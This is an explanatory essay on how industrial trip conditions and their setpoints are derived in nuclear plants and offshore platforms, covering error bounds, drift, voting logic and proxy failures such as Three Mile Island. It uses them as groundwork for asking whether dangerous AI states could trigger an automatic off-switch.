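# Whether dangerous AI states can be defined as trip conditions

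## What a trip condition is and how its setpoint is calculated

An industrial trip is an automatic protective action, usually a shutdown, that starts when a measured quantity crosses a value that engineers chose in advance. Nuclear reactors, refineries, boilers and chemical plants all have trips. In a reactor, the quantity may be the coolant pressure, the water level in a steam generator or the neutron flux (the flow of neutrons in the core, which rises and falls with the reactor's power). If the flux rises above its set value, control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction without needing an operator's approval.

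Lawmakers, AI developers and safety researchers have proposed off-switches for advanced AI systems. Much of the debate is about who would control the switch and whether a capable system could bypass it. But an off-switch also needs a rule for when it acts, and a rule like "when the system becomes dangerous" leaves the decision to whoever is watching. Engineers instead write a trip condition as a calculated limit on something an instrument can measure. The question is whether dangerous AI states can be defined the same way.

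Nuclear power is a good place to see what such a condition takes, because so much of the arithmetic sits in public licensing files.

### The parts of a trip

A trip has a sensor, some logic and a final element. In the neutron flux trip of a pressurised-water reactor, the most common kind of power reactor, detectors outside the reactor vessel produce a current that grows with the flux. Electronics amplify the current and feed it to a bistable, a two-state device that flips when its input passes the setpoint. Engineers call everything from detector to bistable a channel, and a plant has several channels for the same variable. When logic circuits count enough flipped bistables, breakers open and cut the electricity to the coils that hold up the control rods, and the rods fall in. A power failure would also drop the rods, so that failure is safe. In a chemical plant, the final element is more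 often a valve that shuts off fuel or feed.

A trip condition is an exact statement of when a trip must happen. It consists of a trip variable (the quantity the instruments measure), a setpoint (the value at which the trip acts) and any logic that combines the readings. For example, the condition might be "at least two of four channels show neutron flux above 109 percent of rated power", where rated power is the highest steady output the licence allows. Two people looking at the same readings would agree on whether this condition is met.

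An alarm resembles a trip because it also compares a reading with a number, but it only starts a light or a horn. In a refinery, a high alarm usually comes first, then a "high-high" trip, then the design limit of the equipment, as in *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) from PTQ, a magazine for refinery engineers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires automatic protective action for reactors in section 50.36 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.36), published as *Technical specifications* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the code. For plants that reprocess spent fuel, the NRC also accepts an alarm followed by manual action, as long as the correction comes in time.

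A manual trip uses the same breakers and rods as an automatic one but has no setpoint, because its condition is the operator's judgement. *Westinghouse Setpoint Methodology for Protection Systems* (Reagan, Tuley and colleagues, 2000) lists the trips of Beaver Valley Unit 2, a pressurised-water reactor in Pennsylvania. The manual trip is first on the list, with "N.A." where most of the others have a number.

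A screening threshold is a numerical value that marks cases for a closer look, but crossing it doesn't stop anything. For example, a raised blood-sugar reading sends a patient for further tests. A doctor can set the threshold low and accept frequent false alarms because each one leads only to another test, whereas a false trip shuts down a plant.

### The limits around a setpoint

The setpoint calculation starts with the safety limit. For reactors, the NRC defines this in 10 CFR 50.36 as a limit on an important process variable that is necessary to protect the physical barriers between the radioactive material and the outside world. These barriers include the metal tubes around the fuel and the coolant piping. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut it down, report the event and wait for the NRC's permission before restarting.

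The trip is there to keep matters from getting that far. In the regulation its setting has the name "limiting safety system setting", and the operator has to choose it so that "automatic protective action will correct the abnormal situation before a safety limit is ...". A trip that only starts at the safety limit is therefore too late. Signals take time to pass through the electronics, rods take time to fall, and the power can go on rising in the meantime. (This is the rule as it stood in July 2026. The NRC has proposed a rewrite of its reactor licensing rules, 17 measures in one package according to Power Magazine, so the legal text may change.)

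So engineers set another limit, short of the safety limit. This analytical limit is the value at which the safety analysis assumes that the protective action starts. If the action does start there, the plant stays within its safety limit, according to the analysis. The fourth revision of Regulatory Guide 1.105, the NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), covers how to place the setpoint relative to the analytical limit. It mainly endorses an industry standard, ANSI/ISA 67.04.01, from the International Society of Automation. Operators may use other methods if they can justify them. A much longer draft of the guide, the NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), explains the reasoning better, though the agency did not adopt that text. In it, the NRC staff treat analytical limits as surrogate safety limits and hold them to the same requirements.

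The 2014 draft also has a distinction that sounds pedantic and turns out to matter a great deal. The setpoint is the value at which technicians see a channel trip under test, or intend it to trip in service. The trippoint is the value at which the channel really does trip when something goes wrong, with whatever error the instruments have that day. In symbols,

trippoint = measured setpoint + unknown error.

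The setpoint is a fixed number. The trippoint is a random variable, and nobody can know it exactly, even at the moment of measurement. All an engineer can do is to place the fixed number so that the random one very rarely lands beyond the analytical limit. The margin, meaning the distance between setpoint and analytical limit, has to absorb the error. (Westinghouse, the reactor's designer, calls this distance the "total allowance" and keeps the word "margin" for what is left of it after the error.)

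Time matters as much as distance in choosing a setpoint. The process safety time is the period between a failure in the process or its controls and the hazardous event that follows if no safety function intervenes. *Process Safety Time*, published by EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, takes this definition from the international standard IEC 61508. IEC 61511, the companion standard for the process industries, did not define the term until its second edition, according to Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511*. Suppose a tank's inlet valve sticks open when the liquid is one metre below the rim, and the level rises two centimetres a minute. The process safety time is 50 minutes. If the trip acts at 60 centimetres below the rim, 20 minutes have passed and 30 remain to close a second valve. Lowering the setpoint leaves more time but brings the trip closer to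 the tank's normal operating levels.

Engineers don't set every trip very low because the closer a setpoint is to normal operation, the more spurious trips a plant will have. A spurious trip is one that acts when there is no danger.

### From the safety limit to 109 percent

For Beaver Valley's high neutron flux trip, Reagan and colleagues give an analytical limit of 118 percent of rated power and a setpoint of 109 percent. Setting a trip starts with identifying the physical barrier it must protect and ends with a technician adjusting the instrument.

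*Design Bases for the Thermal Overpower ΔT and Thermal Overtemperature ΔT Trip* (Ellenberger, Chen and colleagues, 1986) gives the criterion for preventing fuel from melting in Westinghouse reactors. At 95 percent confidence, 95 percent of the fuel rods must stay below the melting temperature of uranium dioxide. The designers meet this criterion by keeping the calculated temperature at the centre of the fuel below 4,700 °F, about 2,590 °C. No instrument sits at the centre of a fuel pellet, so they calculate the temperature there from power, which instruments can track.

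Their procedure resembles trial and error. It was written for a related trip that infers power from the coolant's rise in temperature instead of from neutron flux, but the figure of 118 percent is the same. The analysts first pick a trip level, typically 118 percent of nominal power. They then simulate malfunctions that push the power up or distort its distribution in the core, such as faulty movements of the control rods or a dilution of the boron that absorbs neutrons in the coolant. They compare the highest local heat rate in those simulations with the rate at which fuel would start to melt. If the heat rate is too high, they lower the trip level or, more often, add a term that lowers it whenever the power distribution becomes lopsided. For some later fuel designs, with restrictions on how the plant is run, Westinghouse found that the starting value of 118 percent was enough without the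 extra term.

The analysis must also include the delay. The accident chapter of a plant's safety report, such as *Accident Analyses* (2018), has a section for the trip points and time delays that the analysts assume, and the operator must show that the equipment is at least that fast. In one reactor's licence table, *Reactor Protective Instrumentation Response Times*, the maximum for the listed signals ranges from 0.58 second for low coolant flow to 1.35 seconds for control-rod positions. The neutron flux signal that guards against local overheating has a limit of 0.75 second. The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report*, for a large European reactor design, describes a type of power surge that limits itself. This effect holds the power down while the safety system responds, and without it a trip of the same speed might be too slow.

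For each source of random error, the ISA standard requires an interval that bounds the error "with a 95-percent probability, at a 95-percent confidence level". This is called the 95/95 criterion. The first percentage is needed because an instrument's error varies from one occasion to the next, and the interval must be wide enough to cover at least 95 percent of all occasions. The second is needed because engineers estimate that variation from a finite number of tests, which may have shown less spread than the instrument really has. They therefore widen the interval until they can be 95 percent confident that it covers at least 95 percent of occasions.

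The fewer test readings an engineer has, the wider the error band must be. If errors follow the bell curve and the engineer knows their standard deviation exactly, a band of 1.96 standard deviations either side would be enough. With 30 readings, the multiplier is about 2.5 in the standard statistical tables, and with 10 readings it is about 3.4. An engineer who will not assume any particular curve can use the largest error in the sample as an upper bound, but needs 59 readings. The chance that 59 independent readings all fall within the lowest 95 percent of errors is 0.95 to the power 59, or 4.8 percent, just under the permitted 5 percent.

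The data often do not exist, in which case the standard lets the engineer choose a bounding value, document the grounds for it and treat it as though it were a 95/95 figure. In the 2014 draft, the NRC staff noted that vendors often supply accuracy figures without saying whether they meet the 95/95 criterion. Reagan and colleagues write that they believe their total is a 95/95 value, but they rely on vendors' data sheets for several of its terms. The procedure is rigorous, but some of its inputs rest on a manufacturer's claim or an engineer's judgement. These are documented so that a reviewer can challenge them.

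Next comes the combination. Independent random errors seldom all reach their worst value in the same direction at the same moment, so engineers add them as the square root of the sum of their squares. A bias is an error that always points the same way. It has no chance of cancelling, so they add it in full at the end. For random errors *e*₁, *e*₂, *e*₃ and a bias *b*, the allowance is

√(*e*₁² + *e*₂² + *e*₃²) + *b*.

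Westinghouse leaves the error values for Beaver Valley blank in the public edition of the study, so this example uses illustrative ones. The random errors are 4, 3 and 2 points, and the bias is 1 point, where a point is one percent of rated power. The squares of the random errors add up to 29, and the square root of 29 is 5.4. Adding the bias gives an allowance of 6.4 points. The analytical limit is 118 percent, so the trip may be set no higher than 111.6 percent. The plant's setpoint of 109 percent is 2.6 points below that maximum.

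If errors follow the bell curve, a single channel with a setpoint of exactly 111.6 would trip beyond the analytical limit about one time in 40. Lowering the setpoint by 2.6 points, to 109, would reduce that to about one time in 550.

If the engineers had simply added the same errors, the allowance would be 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 points, the highest permissible setpoint would be 108, and 109 would fail. Westinghouse used plain addition in its older work, and the NRC reviewers whose evaluation accompanies the report by Ellenberger and colleagues accepted it because plant-by-plant comparisons had shown that it was more conservative than the statistical method. Squaring each error separately is valid only if the errors are independent. Suppose the 3 points were the drift of a sensor and the 2 points the error of the gauge that technicians use to measure that drift. An inaccurate gauge would distort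 the drift measurement, so the formula in Reagan and colleagues adds the two before squaring: √(4² + 5²) + 1 is 7.4, and the ceiling falls to 110.6. Trozzo, Williams and colleagues (2006), in *Westinghouse Setpoint Methodology for Protection Systems*, apply the same rule to a newer reactor, the AP1000. Because its design was not yet final, they had to use typical industry values for the errors, and someone must redo the comparison for each real plant before it receives fuel.

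Other countries calculate setpoints differently. For CANDU reactors, the Canadian heavy-water design, Blake and Attia describe a computer code that calculates the neutron overpower setpoint by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for the uncertain quantities. Stations in Ontario have used the code for more than 20 years.

Some errors arise only during an accident. A broken pipe, for example, can surround a sensor with steam and radiation that distort its reading. Westinghouse uses worst-case values for these effects and adds them directly, like a bias. In the Beaver Valley table, the trip for low water in a steam generator acts at 16.5 percent of the instrument's range. The analysts assume that it acts by 10 percent in a simple loss of feedwater, but only by 0 percent when a feedwater line breaks. Accident-related sensor errors may explain the difference, since a break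 presumably exposes the level sensors to heat and a stopped pump does not.

### Drift

Instruments drift between calibrations, and the setpoint calculation has to allow for drift over the whole interval. The NRC's 2021 guide includes an example that engineers argued over for years. A vendor promises that a transmitter will drift by no more than 0.25 percent of its span in six months, but the plant will calibrate it only every 24 months. If the drift continues in one direction, the total over four six-month periods is 1 percent. If each period's drift is random and independent of the last, the square root of the sum of squares gives 0.5 percent. On a flux channel with a span of 120 percent of rated power, those figures equal 1.2 and 0.6 percentage points of rated power. Engineers have to examine how the transmitters behave to decide which figure to use.

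According to the preface of ISA's *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2018), setpoint drift has led to numerous reports of abnormal occurrences at US plants, and setpoints most often drifted out of compliance because plant owners had left too little room for error. In some cases they had set the trip exactly at the limit in the licence.

Plants therefore test their trip channels routinely. At Beaver Valley the flux trip has a nominal setpoint of 109 percent and an "allowable value" of 109.5 percent. If technicians find the channel outside its tolerance, they must evaluate and recalibrate it, and if this keeps happening, they must look for a deeper fault. According to the 2014 draft, it is safer to overestimate the error when placing a setpoint, but safer to underestimate it when judging whether an instrument has drifted too far, because a generous tolerance would hide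 a faulty channel. The NRC staff wanted the tolerance to cover 95 percent of the change expected from a sound channel. One sound channel in 20 will then look suspect, which the staff thought was an appropriate balance.

### Voting, and the price of a spurious trip

A single channel can fail to trip, or trip for no reason, so plants install several and shut the reactor down only when a minimum number of them trip. Engineers call this voting. In the Westinghouse designs that Ellenberger and colleagues describe, the coolant-temperature trips need two channels out of three in plants with three coolant loops, and two out of four in plants with two or four loops. To compute the benefit, suppose that the channels fail independently and that, in some period, each has a 1 percent chance of missing a real emergency and a 1 percent chance of giving a false signal.

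| Channels needed for a trip | Chance of missing a real emergency | Chance of a spurious trip |
|---|---|---|
| A single channel | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Any one of four | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 25 |
| Two of three | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Two of four | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| All four | 1 in 25 | 1 in 100 million |

Two out of four improves on a single channel in both columns. It also lets technicians take one channel out of service for testing, because the remaining three still work as two out of three.

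The table applies only if the channels fail independently, because voting can't correct an error that all four share. For example, reactor staff calibrate neutron detectors against a heat balance, a separate estimate of the plant's power from the temperature and flow of its water. If the heat balance is wrong, all four channels are wrong together. Such shared errors have to be covered by the error calculation and by diversity, which means having other trips that act on pressure, temperature or flow and would catch the same accident.

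Spurious trips are expensive, since a 1,000-megawatt unit that stands idle for a day fails to deliver 24,000 megawatt-hours. They also disturb the plant in ways that can affect safety. A reactor trip at Beaver Valley immediately trips the turbine as well, because otherwise the turbine would keep drawing steam and overcool the reactor, which would push its reactivity back up and might set off emergency systems unnecessarily. *Analyses of PCC-2 events*, EDF Energy's safety report for the British version of the EPR, includes a section on spurious turbine trips among the accidents it analyses. On the illustrative figures, the setpoint must therefore be below 111.6 but far enough above 100 that ordinary fluctuations at full power do not reach it.

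### Five requirements

Take away the reactor and the practice comes down to five things that a trip condition needs.

1. A variable that someone can read during operation. Neutron flux qualifies because detectors follow it continuously while the reactor runs. A quantity that inspectors can establish only by stopping the plant and opening it up may be very informative, but no trip can act on it.

2. A validated model that links the reading to the harm. A flux of 118 percent means nothing until someone has shown what the fuel does at 118 percent. Before the NRC accepted the Westinghouse method, its reviewers examined comparisons between the simplified power distributions and a more detailed simulation of five kinds of upset, and one key input had held up for 50 rod insertions in nearly 30 plants. Trips that compute their variable from several readings, or that sample the air for leaking gas,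 lean on the model even more heavily.

3. A known bound on measurement error. Without one there is no way to tell whether 109 percent is prudent or reckless. The bound must apply to the actual instrument, in the conditions of the accident and at the end of the calibration interval.

4. Enough time to act. The sensor, the logic and the final element together must be faster than the process, in the worst case and counting from the moment the reading crosses the setpoint.

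5. A shutdown that removes the hazard. The purpose of a safety system, in IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the current edition of IEC 61511, is to achieve or maintain a safe state of the process, and stopping is not always the way there. In 10 CFR 50.36 the NRC tells reprocessing plants to shut down when they exceed a safety limit unless this would further reduce the margin of safety. A parallel rule in the eCFR, for uranium enrichment plants, excepts any shutdown that would increase the risk to the public or the staff. Even a reactor meets the requirement only with help. Right after a trip its fuel still gives off 6 or 7 percent of its former heat through radioactive decay, and pumps must carry that heat away.

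Real plants do not meet all five for every trip. Several trips in the Beaver Valley table, including the neutron flux trip for the first stage of start-up, have a setpoint but no analytical limit and are marked as not used in the safety analysis. Engineers keep these trips as backups, based on judgment and experience. This is acceptable because the safety analysis relies on other trips, but a trip that is the only protection would need to meet all five.

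### Four terms from AI

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from its parameters, a very large set of numbers that a training process adjusts using large amounts of data. Programmers write the training process but do not write the resulting behaviour directly. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A capability is something a model can do, such as finding a security flaw in software, whether or not anyone has asked it to. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, usually a set of tasks with a scoring method.

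## Industrial trips on hazards that cannot be measured directly

Some industrial trips act on quantities that instruments read directly, such as neutron flux and tank level. Engineers also often measure a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the one that matters, and some important reactor trips depend on proxies. An AI system's capabilities and intentions cannot be read directly, so the relevant comparison is with trips that use proxies. Some of these work well and others have failed badly, and how direct the measurement is explains little of the difference.

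### Steam on a fuel rod

In a pressurised-water reactor, water flows past the fuel rods at about 2,250 pounds per square inch (psi), some 150 times atmospheric pressure. Where a rod is hottest, small bubbles form on its surface, break off and collapse in the cooler water. This process, called nucleate boiling, removes heat very well. But if the rod gives off too much heat for the conditions around it, the bubbles merge into a blanket of steam, a change engineers call departure from nucleate boiling (DNB). Steam conducts heat poorly, so the metal tube around the fuel can then overheat and fail.

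No sensor measures DNB, which would start at one spot on one of the more than 40,000 rods in a three-loop Westinghouse core. Engineers calculate how close the worst spot is to DNB. To get the DNB ratio, they divide the heat flux (heat per unit of surface) at which steam should blanket the rod by the actual heat flux there. At a ratio of 1, the rod is at the predicted point of failure. Westinghouse's designers set a minimum of 1.30.

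The extra 0.30 allows for error in the prediction, which comes from a correlation, a formula that engineers fit to experiments on heated rods. The experimental results scatter around the formula. At 1.30, the worst-placed rod meets the 95/95 criterion for avoiding DNB, applied here to the error of a formula instead of an instrument. The limit varies with the correlation. ABB Combustion Engineering gives a 95/95 limit of 1.13 for two others and states the conditions in which each is valid, such as pressures from 1,750 to 2,415 psi for one of them.

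To build a trip, Westinghouse had to translate the ratio into quantities that instruments can read. The main one is ΔT ("delta T"), the difference between the temperature of the water leaving the reactor vessel and that of the water entering it. At a steady flow, ΔT is almost proportional to the reactor's power. But power alone does not determine how close a rod is to DNB, so in the overtemperature ΔT trip that Ellenberger and colleagues describe, the setpoint moves. Circuits in each channel recalculate it continuously:

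ΔT setpoint = *K*₁ − *K*₂ × (average temperature − its nominal value) + *K*₃ × (pressure − its nominal value) − *f*(Δ*I*).

The first term, *K*₁, is a fixed starting value, expressed as a percentage of the ΔT at full power. The second term lowers the setpoint when the coolant's average temperature rises, because hotter water is closer to boiling. A filter on this term also responds to the rate of temperature change, to compensate for delays in the pipes and instruments. The third term lowers the setpoint when the pressure falls, because water boils at a lower temperature under lower pressure.

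The last term, *f*(Δ*I*), accounts for how power is distributed along the height of the core. Two reactors with the same total power can differ in how close they are to DNB if one produces most of its heat near the top. Neutron detectors outside the vessel, each ten feet long, are split into an upper and a lower half, and Δ*I* is the difference between the two signals. A small imbalance doesn't affect the setpoint, but beyond a certain band *f*(Δ*I*) starts to grow and the setpoint comes down.

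If *K*₁ is 120 percent, *K*₂ is 2.22 points per degree Fahrenheit and *K*₃ is 0.1 point per psi, coolant 4 °F warmer than nominal reduces the setpoint by 8.9 points. (The *K*₂ value comes from a real plant, and the other two are illustrative.) Pressure 50 psi too low reduces it by another 5, and a lopsided power shape might reduce it by 3. The setpoint is then 103.1 percent, so a channel that reads a ΔT of 105 percent would trip. In nominal conditions, the same reading would be 15 points below the setpoint.

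### Where the calculation holds

Ellenberger and colleagues derive the constants in two steps. They first assume a reference power shape, a cosine curve whose peak is 1.55 times the average, and compute which combinations of power and inlet temperature bring the DNB ratio down to 1.30. They repeat this for at least four pressures. They assume, pessimistically, that total flow is about 5 percent below the best estimate, that 4.5 percent of it bypasses the fuel, and that the hottest fuel assembly receives a further 5 percent less. In the second step, they replace the cosine with a set of standard lopsided shapes and find the power at which the DNB ratio for each shape reaches 1.30, which gives *f*(Δ*I*).

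All of this is valid only within limits, and much of the design serves to keep the reactor inside them. The correlation covers steam contents up to 15 percent, so the designers reject any operating point where the calculated steam content at the outlet of the hottest channel is higher. Separate trips on high and low pressure keep the pressure in range, another trip limits the power, and safety valves on the steam generators limit the temperature. Another limit serves only to keep ΔT valid as a proxy for power. The water leaving the vessel must stay below its boiling point, because ΔT stops being proportional to power once that water boils. Ellenberger and colleagues state that this limit is not for protecting the core.

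The standard power shapes were a weak point because they came from an older study of plants run under quite different procedures. Westinghouse checked them against a more detailed model that simulated the core and the rest of the plant together. It simulated five upsets: an uncontrolled withdrawal of control rods, a sudden 10 percent increase in steam flow, an accidental full opening of a turbine valve, a dilution of the boron in the coolant with the rods under manual control, and an increase or decrease in boron with the rods under automatic control. Running the detailed model for every starting condition would have taken too much computation, so the analysts used a simpler model to find the worst starting conditions. The *f*(Δ*I*) from the standard shapes was more conservative than the one from the detailed model.

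Westinghouse had argued that the method suited all its plants with these trips, but in 1986 the NRC accepted it only for plants under "constant axial offset control", which keeps the balance of power between the top and bottom of the reactor within a set band. The NRC reviewers agreed that the basic approach still applied with new fuel designs and operating procedures, but they wanted the standard shapes re-examined after any change that could affect the distribution of power in the core.

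Changes of that kind can introduce errors. In 1983 the McGuire plant in North Carolina switched to a new type of fuel, and its analysts raised *K*₂ from 1.33 to 2.22 points per degree. Technicians rescaled the circuits to match, but set the gain of one amplifier too high. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-52* (1991), the amplifier reached its maximum output at an average coolant temperature of about 597 °F, although it was supposed to work up to 630 °F. Above that temperature the setpoint stopped falling, so at 610 °F it would have been about 29 points too high.

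The error lasted eight years, until engineers at Duke Power, the plant's owner, found it in July 1991 while rescaling the circuits for another fuel load. They fixed it within days by replacing resistors. Duke's Catawba plant had the same fault from 592 °F, and another company soon found similar settings at its Braidwood and Byron plants. The fault was in the electronics that applied the model to the thermometer readings; the model and the thermometers were sound. Voting between channels would presumably not have helped, since every channel was scaled by the same method.

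### A computer as the sensor

Combustion Engineering, another American reactor designer, replaced the moving setpoint with computers that calculate the DNB ratio itself. Each of its newer plants has four core protection calculators, and the reactor trips when two of them calculate that the ratio is too low or the local power density too high. CE Nuclear Power's *Common Qualified Platform Core Protection Calculator System* (2000) lists the inputs as the temperatures on both sides of the reactor, the pressure, the neutron flux at three heights, the speed of each coolant pump and the positions of the control rods. The calculators work out the coolant flow from pump speed, without a flow measurement. The NRC's *Reactor Protective System (RPS) Instrumentation* (2004), which explains the standard trip requirements for these plants, states that the calculators "effectively act as the sensor (using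 many inputs)".

The NRC training manual *Core Operating Limit Supervisory System (COLSS)* (2008) describes the weaknesses of the protection calculators. The calculators have to keep the DNB ratio above 1.2 and the heat output below 21 kilowatts per foot of rod in any upset that operators can expect during the plant's life. They must be fast and reliable, which makes them less accurate, so the designers bias them toward the safe side. A second program, COLSS, takes more time and uses instruments that are more accurate but less dependable. It raises alarms but cannot trip the reactor. When COLSS is out of service, operators will probably have to run the plant below full power because they have only the calculators' cruder estimates.

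Each calculator also gets its neutron signal from only one side of the core, so none of them can detect that one side is producing more power than another. Operators must type in a value for this tilt, starting at 2 percent. COLSS has detectors inside the core and sounds an alarm if the real tilt exceeds the typed value. The trip therefore depends partly on operators keeping that value up to date, but the designers knew about this gap, quantified it and gave operators a way to notice when the value is too low.

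### Three Mile Island

The pressuriser is a tall tank connected to a reactor's coolant loop, with water at the bottom and steam above. In normal operation the rest of the loop is full of water, so operators can use the level in this tank to judge how much coolant the whole system holds. On 28 March 1979, the feedwater pumps at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania stopped. The pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened and then failed to close.

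Anderson (1986), in *Analysis of TMI-2 Pressurizer Level Indications*, reconstructed how the water level then changed. From 569 centimetres before the accident, it rose briefly, dropped to 401 centimetres within the first minute, then climbed by about 150 centimetres a minute. By the sixth minute it was above the top of the scale, which ends at 1,016 centimetres. Coolant was escaping through the stuck valve throughout. The pressure had fallen so far that water in the hottest parts of the system began to boil, and the growing pockets of steam pushed water into the pressuriser. Later, the U-shaped dip in the pipe connecting the pressuriser to the loop, and the steam flowing up through that pipe, helped to hold the water there.

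About two minutes into the accident, low pressure correctly triggered the emergency injection of water. But the operators saw the pressuriser filling up. They overrode the automatic signal several times during the accident, switched pumps off and throttled the flow. Between the tenth and seventy-third minutes, they let more water out and put less in to lower the water level in the pressuriser. The reactor kept losing coolant, and eventually the core was uncovered and severely damaged.

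Several investigators later doubted that the level reading was right. They suggested that the water in the instrument lines had released hydrogen bubbles or boiled off, that a pressure shock had damaged the lines, or that heat had damaged the transmitters. Anderson examined and rejected each explanation. The plant had three independent level transmitters, and their readings agreed closely when operators printed them out after 43 minutes and again after 433 minutes. He concluded that the indicated level was correct to within about 4 percent of the instrument's range. Tests in a scaled-down reactor system also reproduced the behaviour.

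So the instruments measured the level correctly, and no amount of voting or calibration would have helped. What broke down was the inference from the level to the amount of coolant, which holds only while the rest of the system is full of liquid. (It was one failure among several. The NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) lists six human, design and mechanical ones, including backup feedwater pumps that were valved off when the accident began.)

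An event at the Beznau plant in Switzerland in August 1974 was a warning of the accident at Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open, steam formed in the coolant loop and the pressuriser level went off the top of its scale for three to five minutes. An operator isolated the valve, and the event ended about ten minutes after it began. Westinghouse wrote a report on it within two weeks. After Three Mile Island, Lanning (1979) asked in an internal NRC memo, *Additional Precursor Event*, whether Westinghouse had ever told the NRC or its own customers.

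### A low level that might never come

Three Mile Island's reactor, made by Babcock & Wilcox, had started injection automatically on low pressure alone. When the NRC looked at other designs after the accident, it found that some Westinghouse plants had the faulty inference built into their logic. Their injection started automatically only if the pressure and the pressuriser level were both low. The NRC's *Preliminary Notification of Event or Unusual Occurrence* (1979) reported on 10 April that, according to preliminary analyses of a small break in the pressuriser, the level might stay high while the pressure kept falling. Injection would then never start automatically. Westinghouse had already advised the plants' owners to have operators start it by hand.

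Four days later, the NRC's *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979) corrected Westinghouse's trip condition by ordering these plants to put the low-level bistables permanently into their tripped state. The logic would then always count the level as low, so low pressure would be enough to start the injection. To prevent the kind of mistake operators had made at Three Mile Island, the bulletin also told them not to override automatic safety systems unless letting them run would make the plant unsafe, and not to rely on the pressuriser level alone.

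The bulletin also contained a new rule for stopping the injection. Once low pressure had triggered it, operators had to keep it going until either a second, low-pressure system had been delivering enough water for 20 minutes, or the injection had run for 20 minutes and the coolant throughout the loops was at least 50 °F below its boiling point. The second condition in effect made operators check that they could infer the amount of coolant from the pressuriser level. That inference is valid only if there are no large pockets of steam in the loops, and such pockets are unlikely when the coolant is well below boiling.

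The simpler logic caused a problem almost immediately. With the level bistables always tripped, technicians could not test the pressure bistables without setting off a real injection. In *Bulletin 79-06A (Revision No. 1)* (1979), issued on 18 April, the NRC therefore allowed plants to return the level bistables to normal during each test and asked plant owners to identify design changes that would solve the problem permanently.

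### Gas on North Sea platforms

Even a gas detector, which responds to the dangerous substance itself, measures the hazard only indirectly. On an offshore platform, the hazard is a cloud of flammable gas large enough to cause a destructive explosion, but a point detector measures only the gas that reaches it. The trip condition is gas at one detector, often confirmed by a second, and it is used as a proxy for a dangerous cloud somewhere in the module.

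The usual layout of gas detectors is based on explosion research that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator, reviewed in 1993. When researchers ignited methane clouds six metres across, the flames did not exceed 100 metres per second, and in propane they stayed below 125. Platform operators concluded that detectors should not miss a cloud of that size, and specified five-metre spacing to allow for compromises during construction.

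Experiments seemed to support the layout. Kelsey and colleagues used data from 64 large gas releases in a mock-up of a platform module to calculate that a five-metre grid of detectors would have detected 62 of them, or 97 percent. The grid would have missed gas that spread horizontally below the lowest detectors, which were 3.9 metres up, and releases too small to produce a detectable concentration.

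Hilditch and McNay, in *Addressing the Problem of Poor Gas Leak Detection Rates on UK Offshore* *Platforms* (2019), set this result beside the leaks that operators had reported to the HSE between 1992 and 2015:

| Size of leak | Recorded releases | Caught by fixed detectors | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 152 | 97 | 63.8% |
| Significant | 1,409 | 770 | 54.6% |
| Minor | 1,058 | 482 | 45.5% |
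| All | 2,619 | 1,349 | 51.5% |

Chance cannot explain a gap this large. Two misses in 64 trials give 95 percent confidence that the true detection rate was above about 90 percent, but only if real leaks and detectors resembled those in the trials, and evidently they did not.

Leaving out minor leaks raises the detection rate only to 55.5 percent, and the detectors missed more than a third of major leaks. The industry's standard explanation, that the statistics include many small leaks the detectors were never meant to catch, is therefore weak. Detection of significant leaks has also worsened, from about 70 percent in 1993 to an average of about 50 percent over the last 15 years of the data.

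Hilditch and McNay suspected that many platforms don't have the layout that the experiments tested, so they examined 27 real layouts on 18 platforms. Only 12 used the grid, and five of those covered at least 80 percent of the floor area, the bottom of the range that large operators usually demand. Even this overstates the coverage, because the calculation ignored the height of each area. In 18 of the 27 areas, some or all of the detectors stood beside equipment that might leak, typically one to three per item, whatever its size. Most were within about a metre of the equipment, but gas escaping at high pressure can pass the detectors as a thin jet and only spread out further away.

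This evidence has gaps. The 18 platforms are about 7.5 percent of those operating in UK waters, and nobody knows how the detectors were laid out where they missed leaks. Hilditch and McNay therefore want operators to submit a detector plan with every leak report. The reports also look unreliable in places. Among significant leaks, for instance, the detectors seem to have caught almost only those from smaller holes, which makes little physical sense. The experiments were weighted towards large releases, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. But even the major leaks alone compare poorly with the experiments, at 64 percent against 97.

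The experiments showed that detection took longer, and sometimes failed, when gas clouds were small or grew slowly. However, the regulator, the HSE, notes in *Fire and Gas Detection* that the tests covered too few kinds of release to represent conditions in practice. The same document puts the effective detection rate at about 60 percent over an earlier eight-year period. Air movement also matters a great deal, yet platform operators rarely survey it. The summary of the HSE's *Fixed flammable gas detector systems on offshore installations* says it is difficult at present to assess how well a network of detectors performs.

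Computer models could help place detectors better, but they can be fitted too closely to the leaks that someone thought to simulate. Hilditch and McNay cite a study by Benavides-Serrano and colleagues, who optimised a layout for a random 75 percent of their simulated leaks and found that it did worse on the other 25 percent. A similar gap between tests and real use affects evaluations of AI models.

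### Validated and unvalidated proxies

A gas detector is a more direct instrument than a core protection calculator, which infers the state of the hottest spot in a reactor core from thermometers, pump speeds and a formula. But the calculator is arguably the sounder basis for a trip, because having a validated model within a known operating range matters more than directness.

Validation is possible for DNB because engineers can produce it repeatedly in test rigs with electrically heated rods, without damaging a reactor, and record the conditions in which it starts. For gas, researchers validated the link between the size of a cloud and the force of the explosion. A gas trip also depends on the link between a leak on a working platform and a reading at a detector, which rested on 64 releases in one kind of module and an assumption about layouts that was often false.

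Knowing the range in which a proxy is reliable is a separate matter, as the pressuriser showed. In normal operation its level was an excellent guide to the amount of coolant, and years of this gave operators good reason to trust it. But those years provided almost no evidence about a system full of steam, the only situation in which relying on the reading could do serious harm. A trip depends on its proxy working in abnormal conditions, so a record of being right in normal operation is not enough. The trip also needs an independent reading, such as the gap between the coolant's temperature and its boiling point, to show when the proxy has left its range.

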